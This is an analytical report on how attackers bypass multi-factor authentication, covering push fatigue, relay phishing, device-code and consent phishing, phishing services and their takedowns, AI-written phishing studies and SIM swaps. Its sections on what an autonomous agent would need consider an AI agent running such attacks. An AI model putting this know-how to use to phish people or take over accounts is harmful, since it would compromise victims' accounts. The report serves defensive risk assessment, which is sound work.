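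The number of cases also matters. A rise from 35% to 65% could be from 7 cases in 20 to 13 in 20, or from 70 in 200 to 130 in 200, and the larger samples would be much better evidence of a real change. I would treat the rise as a sign that Talos's responders often meet attackers who can handle MFA, and put little weight on the near doubling.

### Why many victims can have MFA even if it works

Responders regularly find victims who had MFA, although Microsoft's login data shows that MFA cuts the risk of compromise by about 99%. These findings are consistent because the share of victims with MFA rises as more people adopt it, as it did in Microsoft's figures.

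Let m be the share of accounts with MFA, and r the risk for such an account relative to one without. If an account without MFA has a risk p of compromise, then out of N accounts

compromised accounts with MFA = N × m × p × r

compromised accounts without MFA = N × (1 − m) × p

Dividing the first by the sum of the two cancels N and p, which leaves

share of compromised accounts that had MFA = mr / (mr + 1 − m)

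The 99.22% estimate for 2022 corresponds to r = 0.0078. The table applies this value of r to a million accounts, with a 1% risk for those without MFA.

| Accounts with MFA | Compromised, with MFA | Compromised, without MFA | Total | Share of victims with MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 50% | 39 | 5,000 | 5,039 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 70 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 7% |
| 99% | 77 | 100 | 177 | 44% |
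| 100% | 78 | 0 | 78 | 100% |

As MFA adoption rises from half of all accounts to 99%, the number of compromised accounts falls by 96%, but the share of them that had MFA rises from under 1% to 44%. An investigator who saw only the compromised accounts might conclude that MFA had stopped working. If every account at an organisation has MFA, every compromised account will have had it, however effective MFA is.

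The formula also works in reverse, as in the calculation from Microsoft's 2020 conference figures. If 44% of compromised accounts had MFA, the reduction in risk depends on how many accounts had it overall: about 99% if 99% of all accounts did, 91% if 90% did, and 21% if half did. The 44% figure is therefore consistent with both an excellent defence and a poor one, and it means little without the adoption rate among comparable accounts that were not compromised. Responders do not normally have that rate, because they investigate the victims.

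The value of r also depends on the attacker. Most attacks in Microsoft's data are bulk password guessing. Victims rarely call Mandiant about a single hijacked mailbox, so incident responders see more of the attackers who choose a target and persist. In Google's 2018 data, about 24% of targeted attempts got past a text-message code. If r were 0.24 for such attackers and 90% of accounts had MFA, 68% of the accounts they compromised would have had MFA.

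That result is close to Talos's 65%, but only by coincidence. Talos counts cases, each covering a whole organisation and possibly many accounts, and its category includes more than bypassed MFA. The calculation shows only that a high figure is to be expected from responders whose clients mostly use MFA, even if MFA stops three out of four targeted attempts.

The table also uses the same r at every level of adoption. Attackers adapt, so the totals in the last two rows are probably too low.

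### Attacks that never reach an investigator

The largest gap in the breach data is the attacks that MFA stopped. Suppose an organisation's second factor blocks a thousand logins with stolen passwords, and then an intruder gets in by talking the help desk into a reset. Only the successful intrusion would add to Mandiant's or Verizon's totals, and MFA would appear in that case only as something the intruder defeated.

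The entry figures also leave out some successful intrusions. Kutscher notes that intruders using one espionage tool stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the record of the first entry is gone by the time anyone looks. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases with a known way in, so they probably underrepresent intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

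Attackers who choose another way in because of MFA are even harder to count. Kutscher reports that better automated email defences led criminals to turn to the phone, and a similar shift could explain part of the growth in exploits. Verizon reports that basic web application attacks, in which stolen credentials are the most common technique, fell from 18% of breaches to 10% in a year. It suggests that defenders may be making attackers work harder, or that intruders now do more after getting in, which would put the same kind of break-in in a different category. The share was 9% the year before it reached 18%, so the fall may only have reversed an unusual rise.

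The share of breaches due to each cause is not enough to work out how many break-ins MFA prevents. Suppose that intruders break into 100 organisations, 40 with stolen passwords and 60 through software flaws. All 100 then adopt MFA, which stops 39 of the 40 password attacks. If those 39 attackers give up, 61 break-ins remain, 98% of them through software flaws. If 20 of the 39 come back and get in through a flaw, there are 81 break-ins, 99% of them through software flaws. The shares are almost the same, but MFA prevented 39 break-ins in the first case and only 19 in the second. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to compare organisations that adopted MFA with similar ones that did not, counting all break-ins at both before and after the change.

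## Repeated push prompts

Push fatigue requires little technical skill. An attacker who has a user's password enters it on the real login page, and the service sends a push prompt to the user's phone. If the user denies or ignores the prompt, the attacker tries again, which triggers another one. Once the user approves a single prompt, the service issues a session token to the attacker's browser, where the login began.

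The same weakness affects automated phone calls and text messages that ask the user only to confirm a login. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) listed both, along with push notifications, as the main targets Microsoft was seeing.

### What a bare approval leaves out

A user answers a simple push prompt with only a yes or a no, and nothing links that answer to the screen where the login began, so a tap from somebody half asleep counts as much as one from somebody at the keyboard. Asking for a PIN on the phone doesn't solve this, because the PIN shows that the phone's owner approved the login, not that the owner started it. Weinert classes "enter your PIN to approve" with the simple approvals. An attacker's prompt is even harder to recognize if it arrives during a real login, when the user is expecting one.

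People approve false prompts for at least two reasons. Duo, Cisco's MFA service, uses the term "push harassment" for a run of prompts that wears the user down, and reserves "push fatigue" for habitual approval by people who see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Each prompt takes little time. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that a Duo prompt added nearly eight seconds to a login on average.

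### Uber and Cisco in 2022

In September 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems through an outside contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intruder probably bought the contractor's Uber password on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. The intruder then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the intruder out until the contractor accepted one of the requests.

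From there the intruder reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. The intruder posted a company-wide message, downloaded some internal Slack messages, and accessed or downloaded invoice data. Uber found no sign of access to the systems that run its apps or to its databases of sensitive customer information.

HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again* relays press reports in which the attacker described texting an Uber employee, posing as corporate IT, and persuading the employee to reveal a password. Uber instead believes the intruder bought the password, and its statement mentions no message or call to the contractor. Uber had the logs and outside investigators, so its account of how the intruder got the password is probably more reliable, though it does not rule out a text message.

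Cisco learned of an intrusion into its network on May 24, 2022. Cisco Talos (2022) traced the password to an employee's personal Google account, which the attacker had taken over. The employee had saved Cisco credentials in Chrome, which had copied them to that account. The attacker sent the employee many push prompts. Over several days, people claiming to represent support organisations the employee trusted also called and pressed the employee to accept a prompt, which the employee eventually did.

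That approval let the attacker into Cisco's VPN. The attacker then registered several new devices for MFA and no longer needed the employee to approve logins. Cisco's response team noticed the intrusion when the attacker gained administrator rights and logged in to multiple systems. By then, or soon after, the attacker had copied a folder from one employee's online storage and a set of employee authentication data. Talos saw typing errors in some of the attacker's commands, a sign that a person was entering them.

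At both companies, the password leaked from a personal device or account, and the push prompts kept the attacker out until a user gave in and approved one. Cisco's description of its incident does not show whether the calls or the number of prompts led the user to approve.

### If one user in a hundred approves

Weinert reports that "about 1% of users" accept a simple approval request on the first try. He credits Microsoft's studies but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear how many users they covered or whether the prompts came from real attackers. The figure is at least plausible, since attackers got into 0.97% of the accounts that used Microsoft's push prompt in the leaked-password sample that Meyer and colleagues examined. The close match may be partly luck, because the 0.97% includes break-ins over 30 days, after any number of prompts.

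A 1% rate sounds low, but the risk adds up across many people, as it did in the earlier example of 50 employees. If each person approves with probability p, and the attacker prompts n people once each, then

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| People prompted once | Expected approvals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
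| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The attacker needs a valid password for every person in the first column. If 1% of employees at a 10,000-person company had a leaked password that still worked, the attacker would have valid passwords for 100 people.

The formula assumes that people decide independently and that each has the same 1% chance of approving. Neither assumption is quite true. One employee who reports a strange prompt may lead the security team to warn everybody else, and organisations differ in how well they train their staff. Suppose nobody approves in half of all organisations, and each person has a 2% chance of approving in the other half. The average is still 1%, but the average chance that at least one of 100 colleagues approves falls from 63% to 43%.

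Independence is a much worse assumption for repeated prompts to one person. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 20 prompts would be 18%. But someone who has refused 19 prompts may be suspicious and refuse the next one, or may approve it to stop the notifications. Weinert gives no approval rate for later prompts, so the 1% figure doesn't show how much repeated prompting helps an attacker.

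### Number matching and other defences

Number matching makes the user copy a number from the login screen into the phone. Microsoft uses two digits, while Duo lets the organisation choose from three to six, as Boston University's *Verified Duo Push* explains. In a push fatigue attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so a user who only wants the prompts to stop has to guess. A two-digit guess has about a 1% chance of being right. If 1% of users tried to approve and each guessed once, about one user in 10,000 would let the attacker in.

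Microsoft first offered number matching as a preview in November 2021, and almost 10,000 enterprises were using it by September 2022. Microsoft would require it for everyone who used its push notifications from May 8, 2023 (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching*). Microsoft (2025) later told customers that users who log in on the same device as their Authenticator app would see a yes-or-no question instead of a number. An attacker's login starts on a different device, so it should still produce a number if the service correctly tells the two devices apart.

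Prompts can also show the name of the app someone is trying to open and a location estimated from the IP address. These details help only if the user reads them and notices something is wrong. A user whose VPN regularly makes the location wrong may learn to ignore the location.

Weinert writes that in studies at live customers, number matching and the added details together "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled". This is the strongest result available for either measure, but he gives no counts and doesn't separate their effects. Number matching probably accounts for most of the effect, since it blocks careless approvals without relying on the user's attention. "Eliminated" presumably refers to successful attacks, because number matching alone doesn't stop an attacker from sending prompts.

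Microsoft later began to withhold prompts for logins that look risky, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* describes. The phone gets no notification, and the login page tells the user to open the app instead. Somebody who isn't logging in never sees that page, so they have nothing to approve. Microsoft counted more than 6 million notifications prevented this way, but the count does not show how many came from attackers or how many of those users would have approved.

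Another option, which Maddison suggests in *Microsoft thinks it has a new way to make 2FA security better*, is to cap the number of prompts and alert administrators or lock the account when somebody exceeds the cap. Locking the account also shuts out the real user, and a cap on each account does nothing against an attacker who sends one prompt each to many people. Lafayette College, which uses Duo, explains that Duo's risk checks look for two patterns of failed logins, "push harassment" of a single user and "push spray" against many.

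An unexpected prompt is also a warning, because it normally means somebody else has the password. Microsoft's service can raise users' risk rating when they don't approve a suspicious login, and an organisation can require users with that rating to change their password. Weinert recommends this for users who still have simple prompts. Once the password changes, the attacker can no longer trigger prompts.

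### Why a caller can still succeed

Number matching ties the phone to a login screen but can't show who is using that screen. An attacker in contact with the user can pass on the number, and if the user types it in, the service receives a correct answer. Weinert acknowledges this, but notes that the attacker would have to share the number through a separate channel, "which the user shouldn't accept". Protection then depends on the user's judgement again, though the attacker now has to win the user's trust at the moment of the login. The people who phoned Cisco's employee were already attempting something similar.

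Attackers still ask users directly for approval. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) warned of callers who pose as phone company staff and ask customers to approve a login or read out a code. The University of Toronto's *Phish* (2025) warned in October of a message that told recipients to accept any Duo prompt they received. A message sent in advance can work when approval takes only a tap, but it cannot include a number that the service generates at login.

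How often a caller gets past number matching is unknown. The closest evidence comes from simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff. In its 2026 report, Verizon gives a median success rate of about 2% for simulations by phone call or text message and 1.4% for email. The phone and text figure is based on only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email, and the campaigns did not specifically test number matching. A passkey prevents this particular attack because the user has no number to type in for somebody else.

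### How common the method remains

Microsoft saw about 6,000 push fatigue attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023, according to its summary of its 2023 defence report. In its breakdown for spring 2025, attacks on MFA itself made up 0.0033% of alerts. That share of the 38 million identity detections a day that Microsoft counted that year is about 1,250 a day for all attacks on MFA, which suggests a decline. A fall of that size would fit with the move to compulsory number matching, but Microsoft may have counted differently in the two reports.

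By contrast, push fatigue, which Verizon calls prompt bombing, appeared in large numbers for the first time in the data for Verizon's 2025 report. It accounts for the 14% of social engineering incidents that DomainTools cites. Verizon attributes its appearance mainly to better reporting by the organisations that supply its data, and links the high rate to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns that sent prompts to many targets worldwide. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary company. In a separate set of Microsoft 365 logs, token theft was the most common method in attacks on MFA, at 31%.

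There is less evidence from 2026. Verizon's 2026 chapter on social engineering discusses phone calls and fake help-desk chats at length, but not prompt bombing. Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* attributes 35% of its social engineering cases to a group of methods that includes prompt bombing, malicious adverts and text messages, so prompt bombing alone must account for less. Cisco Talos still listed push fatigue among the frequent ways of bypassing MFA in the second quarter of 2026. Attackers evidently still use prompt bombing, but its current share of break-ins is unclear.

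### What an autonomous agent would need

An agent would need a valid password, repeated login attempts and a person who approves one of them. Software can test leaked passwords without help, but the supply of passwords depends on earlier thefts and mistakes, such as the infected device in the Uber case or the work password that the Cisco employee saved in a personal browser.

Software can handle the login attempts almost entirely. A program can start a login, wait for the answer and try again at any hour, until the service holds back the prompts, locks the account or forces a new password. It can target many accounts at once, which raises the chance of at least one approval without making any one person more likely to approve. After an approval, software could also use the session and, if the service allows it, register a new device, as Cisco's attacker did.

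The approval has to come from a person. A user can approve a simple prompt with one careless tap. With number matching, the agent must also reach the user during the login and persuade them to type in the number shown on the agent's login screen. AI voice calls could replace the human caller, but the user would still have to enter the number.

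## Phishing sites that relay the real login

A relay phishing site passes messages between the victim and the real service, so the victim completes a real login but the attacker receives the session token. The site can automatically pass on the number required for number matching to anyone who opens the link, while an attacker on the phone can do this with only one person at a time.

### The relay, message by message

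Suppose an employee follows a link to a false copy of the company's webmail login.

1. The false site shows the victim the service's login page.
2. The victim enters a username and password. The false site sends them to the real service, which finds them correct.
3. The service asks for a second factor, and the false site shows the victim the same request.
4. The victim responds, either on the false page or on their phone.
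5. The service accepts the response and sends a session token to the other end of the connection, which is the false site.
6. The false site keeps the token. An attacker who loads it into a browser is logged in as the victim.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, describes the phishing service Tycoon 2FA as a transparent reverse proxy, a server that fetches pages from the real site and passes them to the victim. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* instead describes imitation Microsoft and Google login pages that forward what the victim types to the real site. The real site's login checks give the same result with either method.

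Encryption does not prevent this, because the victim has one encrypted connection to the false site, and the false site has another to the real service. Each connection is secure against outsiders, but the false site can read everything sent over both.

| Second factor | What happens in step 4 | Why the service accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or app | The victim types the code into the false page, which forwards it | The code is correct, unused and still valid |
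| Simple push prompt | The victim taps approve on the phone | The approval comes from the registered phone |
| Push prompt with number matching | The false page shows the number from the real login, and the victim types it into the phone | The number belongs to the login that the false site started |

The phishing site forwards a code within moments, so the code is still valid when it reaches the real site. Victims are also more likely to approve a push prompt here than in a push fatigue attack, because they are expecting one. If the prompt shows a location, it will probably be that of the attacker's server, which may be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

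### The same login with a passkey

If the real service is at example.com and the false site is at example.net, the false site can still relay the password. In step 3 the service sends its challenge, which the false site can also pass on unchanged. But to get a signature, the false page must also specify to the victim's browser which site's passkey it is requesting.

A phishing page at example.net cannot get a passkey signature to forward to the real site, example.com. If the page requests the example.com passkey, the browser blocks the request before it reaches the authenticator because that name does not match the page's address. If it requests an example.net passkey, the authenticator finds none.

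Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the attacker would not benefit, because the signature also covers the false page's address. The false site could not change that address to the real site's without invalidating the signature, and it could not sign a new copy without the private key on the victim's device.

### Accounts that still accept a code

Many accounts with a passkey also accept a code from a text message or an app, in case the user loses the device or logs in on an old computer. The phishing site controls what the victim sees, so it can leave out the passkey option and ask only for a code. A user whose passkey has failed before may not find this suspicious.

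An account's vulnerability to relay sites depends on which login methods it accepts, not which one its owner normally uses. If 90% of a company's staff log in with passkeys but every account still accepts an app code, a relay site can target all of the accounts. NIST requires level 2 services to offer a phishing-resistant option, but this does not close the gap because the services may keep weaker options too.

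An organisation can stop relay sites from exploiting weaker login methods by accepting only passkeys and security keys, and giving each user a second passkey or a security key as a spare. Somebody will eventually lose both, and their account will then be only as safe as the recovery process.

### An operator who chooses the next screen

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Island described a phishing platform where a person relays the login. According to The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026), the sites posed as advertising tools for AI chatbots and invited visitors to connect their Google, Meta, TikTok or Okta accounts. The connect button opened what looked like a new browser window with a trusted address in its address bar, but the window was drawn inside the phishing page. A visitor who checked that address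 would have found it correct. A passkey would still not have worked on the phishing site, because the browser uses the address it actually loaded.

When a visitor entered a password, the attacker immediately tried it on the real service. A human operator followed the victim's progress and chose what the victim saw next, such as a request for a text-message or app code, a push approval, or a number-matching screen. The operator could also reject a code and request another, or keep the victim waiting. Island listed no screen that requests a passkey, so the operator would choose the fallback method if the account had one.

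The operator sees what the real service requests and chooses the matching screen. Relay services such as Tycoon 2FA already do this without a person, so the platform's use of an operator doesn't show that one is needed. A human operator may still be useful when a service requests something unexpected or a victim hesitates.

### Device-code phishing

Two other attacks do not need a false login page. One exploits a login feature for televisions, printers and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The device displays a short code, and its owner types the code into the service's website on a phone or computer and logs in there. The service then gives the device its own access to the account.

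In device-code phishing, the "device" is the attacker's software:

1. The software asks the real service to connect a new device and receives a short code.
2. The attacker sends the code to the victim with a reason to enter it.
3. The victim opens the service's real page, enters the code, and completes the login, including the second factor.
4. The service issues tokens to the attacker's software.

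The attacker never sees the password. Victims complete the second factor "for the attacker's session", as Apostol writes in *EvilTokens*. According to Coralogix's *Evil Token*, the attacker receives an access token and a refresh token, which software can exchange for new access tokens without another login. Attackers have used these tokens to copy email, send phishing messages to colleagues and register new devices.

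A passkey does not help here because the victim is on the real site. The browser finds the correct address, the authenticator has the right key, and the signature is valid. The weakness is similar to that of the simple push prompt, since nothing shows that the person who typed the code also has the device that requested it.

Organisations can block device-code logins except for equipment that needs them. Microsoft now treats these logins as high-risk in its guidance, according to VPN Central's *EvilTokens turns Microsoft's device code flow into a phishing tool*.

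### Consent phishing and UNC6040

In consent phishing, the victim authorises an app instead of a device. Services such as Microsoft 365 and Salesforce let other companies' apps read a user's mail or records once the user approves the request on a consent page. An attacker who controls an app needs only that approval. The consent page is real, and a user who is already logged in may not have to provide a second factor. The app then receives its own access token, which can keep working after the user changes their password.

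UNC6040 is Google's name for a group that stole customer records from companies' Salesforce databases in 2025. Google's threat researchers described its methods that June in *The Cost of a Call*. Members of the group phoned employees, posed as IT support, and directed them to Salesforce's own page for connecting apps. There they approved an altered version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk. Employees connected the app by entering a short code, the same mechanism that device-code phishing uses. The app could then export the records that the employee's account could reach. Google found that in every case the group had deceived people rather than exploited a flaw in Salesforce.

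In June 2025 the attackers copied data from one of Google's own Salesforce databases, which held contact details and notes on small and medium-sized businesses.

Consent phishing was the rarest type of attack in Microsoft's breakdown for spring 2025, but in the UNC6040 campaign, approving one app could expose a company's whole customer list. The most direct defence is to let only administrators approve new apps, so that an employee on the phone with an attacker can't approve one.

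### Phishing services for rent

Few attackers build their own relay sites. Tycoon 2FA rented out ready-made ones, with prices starting at about $120, according to Cloudflare. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, including more than 55,000 Microsoft customers. Its phishing succeeded against more than 100 members of Health-ISAC, a security network for the health sector.

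On March 4, 2026, Microsoft and Europol announced a joint action against the service. Microsoft seized 330 domains under an order from a US federal court in New York, and authorities in Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom seized other infrastructure.

Microsoft also says that Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts it blocked by mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must refer to a much narrower category than all phishing emails. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter counts 2.4 billion phishing emails in June 2026; 30 million would be little more than 1% of that, and phishing can't have grown fifty-fold in a year.

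Reports of what happened after the seizure seem to conflict. CrowdStrike saw activity drop to a quarter of its earlier level on March 4 and 5, then return to normal. It concluded that successful account takeovers showed "no material decline". Microsoft says that emails linked to the service had fallen 92% by June.

Timing explains much of the difference. By Microsoft's figures, volume fell only 15% in March, which fits what CrowdStrike saw that month, and the steepest drop came in May. Another reason is that CrowdStrike counted compromised accounts among its customers, while Microsoft counted emails.

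Microsoft's 92% is also somewhat generous to the takedown, because it compares June with the average for the second half of 2025. Working back from the monthly changes gives the volume just before the action:

| Period | Emails linked to Tycoon 2FA |
|---|---|
| Monthly average, July to December 2025 | 15.1 million |
| February 2026 (calculated) | 8.7 million |
| March (calculated) | 7.4 million |
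| April (calculated) | 5.8 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |

Volume had already fallen by about 40% before the seizure, and it fell by 86% from February to June. Microsoft found no other service that had taken over at a similar scale by the end of June, but its *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September.

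The security company eSentire found that Tycoon 2FA's operators had also adopted device-code phishing by May 2026, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Abuse OAuth Device Code Flow to Steal Microsoft 365 Tokens*.

EvilTokens specialised in that method. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. They got AI tools that searched a compromised inbox for the best way to make money from it. In September 2026, Microsoft and Health-ISAC took the service offline through a US court. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, whom Microsoft described as alleged operators, and released them on bail.

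Slashdot's *Microsoft Helps Take Down Massive Automated, AI-Powered Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes in over 10,000 organisations. That is little more than one inbox per organisation, so most of the platform's customers were apparently targeting many organisations rather than many inboxes in each. Coralogix, also citing Microsoft, writes that device-code campaigns had been compromising hundreds of organisations a day since mid-March. Even 100 a day would total about 18,000 by mid-September, well above the 10,000 in Microsoft's count. The daily rate may have fallen later, or the daily figures may have included some organisations more than once.

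Police and companies acted against several other phishing services:

- RaccoonO365, Tycoon 2FA's main competitor, lost 338 websites to a US court order that Microsoft (2025) obtained. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* adds that arrests followed in Nigeria in December 2025.
- Interpol led an operation against SniperDz, a service about ten years old, as Poireault (2026), in *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*, reports.
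- The FBI took down Outsider, which had used over a million phishing addresses to steal passwords and card details, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*. By September it had produced 700 new pages, as Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*, found.
- Police seized more than 200 servers from Kratos in July 2026. The Russian-language report by Antipov (2026), in *1800 преступников. 15 тысяч кампаний в месяц. 35 стран жертв*, gives it 1,800 criminal users and 15,000 campaigns a month.
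- In October 2026 Microsoft and Health-ISAC seized the domains of a Chinese-language market behind more than a billion messages, as Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Disrupts Chinese-Language Phishing Market Behind 1B+ Messages*, describes.

Counts of messages and web addresses measure how active these services were, but not how many MFA-protected accounts they broke into. Takedowns also move customers to competing services. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) attributes Tycoon 2FA's popularity partly to earlier action against competitors, including RaccoonO365. That action can explain only part of it, because Tycoon 2FA was already dominant by mid-2025, before Microsoft seized RaccoonO365's websites.

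### Experiments with AI-written phishing

A relay site works only if someone opens it, so the email matters as much as the software. Early experiments with AI-written phishing emails gave mixed results. In one with 112 participants, AI-written emails had click rates of up to 44%, compared with 79% for emails written by people trained in psychological manipulation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 university employees and found AI-written messages about as effective as human-written ones.

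*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest later experiment on personalised emails. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university during their regular security training. For 3,310 of them, software searched the web for the person's email address, and AI models summarised the results and wrote a personal email. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to another 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing per email. Everybody else got one of two generic emails.

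| Email | Sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by the researcher | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The AI's rate was 10.4% of emails delivered.

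Among comparable people, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues conclude. Their comparison overstates the effect because only people with information about them online could get a personal email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The study did send generic emails to 600 people who had information online, and they clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails: 5.6% to 7.6% for the AI's generic email and 3.3% to 6.1% for the human one, depending on how much the web search had found. For those with the most information online, personalisation made almost no difference (6.3%, against 5.6% for the AI's generic email and 5.3% for the human one), apparently because the models turned rich profiles into vaguer emails.

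The researcher did more than twice as well as the AI. With only 99 delivered emails, the true human rate could be from about 16% to 33%, but even the low end is above the AI's rate. The comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, both for privacy and to imitate a cautious attacker. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial.

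AI took about 45 seconds and $0.03 per email, or roughly $0.30 per click. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, or nearly half an hour per click.

The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which may have raised them, although the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

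*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) compared click rates among 101 participants in four groups. Fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for AI emails that a person had improved and 12% for the control group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* had already reported the same rates in 2024, so the experiment is older than the 2026 paper. The AI emails worked far better than the control emails, but with about 25 people in each group, each rate has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between AI and the experts.

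Other recent studies asked people for their opinions instead of measuring their behavior. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had 180 US workers judge emails written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the model was given only their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. This rose to 43.0% when the model was also given their job, a colleague's name and a shared project. Wrong details made people suspicious, such as a mention of lesson plans to someone who never wrote any. Participants knew that every message was fake, and the study included no human-written emails for comparison. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic than samples of real phishing, at 4.17 against 3.77. Real phishing is often crude, though, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with emails written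 by a human expert.

These studies measured only clicks or opinions. None required participants to enter a password or provide a second factor, so the share of people who would have completed a relayed login is unknown. If one in ten of those who clicked had completed it, 1,000 personalised emails at the 10% click rate would have produced about ten session tokens.

### What an autonomous agent would need

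An agent would need a relay site or a supply of device codes, a convincing message, a victim who acts on it, and a way to use the token while it is still valid.

Rented services already automate the relay and the first use of the token. CrowdStrike observed that Tycoon 2FA automatically logged in to the victim's Microsoft account once it had the password and the second factor. Sending emails in bulk doesn't require AI either. Microsoft reported that on June 1, 2026, one attacker used ordinary scripts to send payment-fraud emails to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

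An agent can rent a phishing service only if the seller cooperates. Tycoon 2FA's operator turned away Microsoft's investigators because they had no trusted go-between, and an unknown agent might be refused too. An agent that wrote its own relay software would not need a seller, but it would still need domains and hosting from companies that can shut them down.

AI has mainly been shown to help with the phishing message and with what comes after the login. Czybik and colleagues built software that turned an email address into a finished personalized email without human help, though people checked every email before it was sent and removed four. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes real attacks with AI-assisted lures, in which people who bought the service also used AI as a tool to search stolen inboxes. An AI agent that could do each of these tasks would still have to connect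 them, choose its targets and react when a login didn't go as expected, as the operators of the fake advertising sites did by hand.

The agent still needs a victim to open the link and enter a code, approve a prompt, or authorise a device or an app. If the account accepts only passkeys, even a fully deceived victim cannot finish a relayed login. The agent would then have to get the victim to authorise a device or an app on the real site, and an administrator can block both.

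## SIM swaps and help-desk resets

Unlike relay phishing, which needs a mistake by the account's owner, a SIM swap or help-desk reset can succeed without the owner doing anything. In a SIM swap, a phone company employee moves the owner's number to a SIM card the attacker controls. In a help-desk reset, a support desk employee replaces the owner's second factor with the attacker's. The service then accepts the attacker's device as the owner's, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a code or forge a signature.

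Companies can't simply remove these powers, because people who lose a phone or break a SIM card need somebody to replace it.

### How a phone number changes hands

A phone company links each phone number to one SIM card and sends the number's calls and text messages to that card. When a customer replaces a card, the company links the number to the new one. In a SIM swap, an attacker poses as the customer and gets the company to link the number to the attacker's card. The victim's phone loses service, and codes sent by text message go to the attacker. In a related fraud, the port-out, the attacker has the number moved to a different phone company.

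App codes, push prompts and passkeys depend on keys stored on the victim's device rather than on the phone number. A SIM swap can therefore bypass them only if the service accepts a text message as a fallback.

Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well five US phone companies checked requests to move a number to a new SIM card (*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, 2020). They opened ten prepaid accounts at each company and used each account for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service to request a swap for each number, acting as an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. They obtained 39 of the 50 numbers.

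| Company | Numbers moved, out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Staff skipped the check (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Staff skipped the check (3) |

The three large companies accepted details of recent calls or the last payment as proof of identity. An outsider can influence both records without logging in, so knowing their contents proves very little. Callers also had to pass only one check, no matter how many they had already failed.

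At Tracfone and US Mobile, the research assistants who called never answered a question correctly, but nine swaps went through because the companies' software let employees make the change without completing a check. If the software had required a completed check, all 20 attempts at these two companies would have failed. A real attacker might still have done better than the research assistants, since many of the answers were in public records.

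All 30 attempts at the large companies succeeded, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 90%. But these attempts were on prepaid accounts in 2019, when such accounts made up about a fifth of US mobile connections. The researchers tried only three ordinary contract accounts and found tentative signs of stronger checks. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

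Lee and colleagues also examined 145 websites that offered codes by text message. On 17 of them, users could have accounts that an attacker could open with a SIM swap alone, because the site used text messages to the same phone number both to reset the password and to deliver the second factor.

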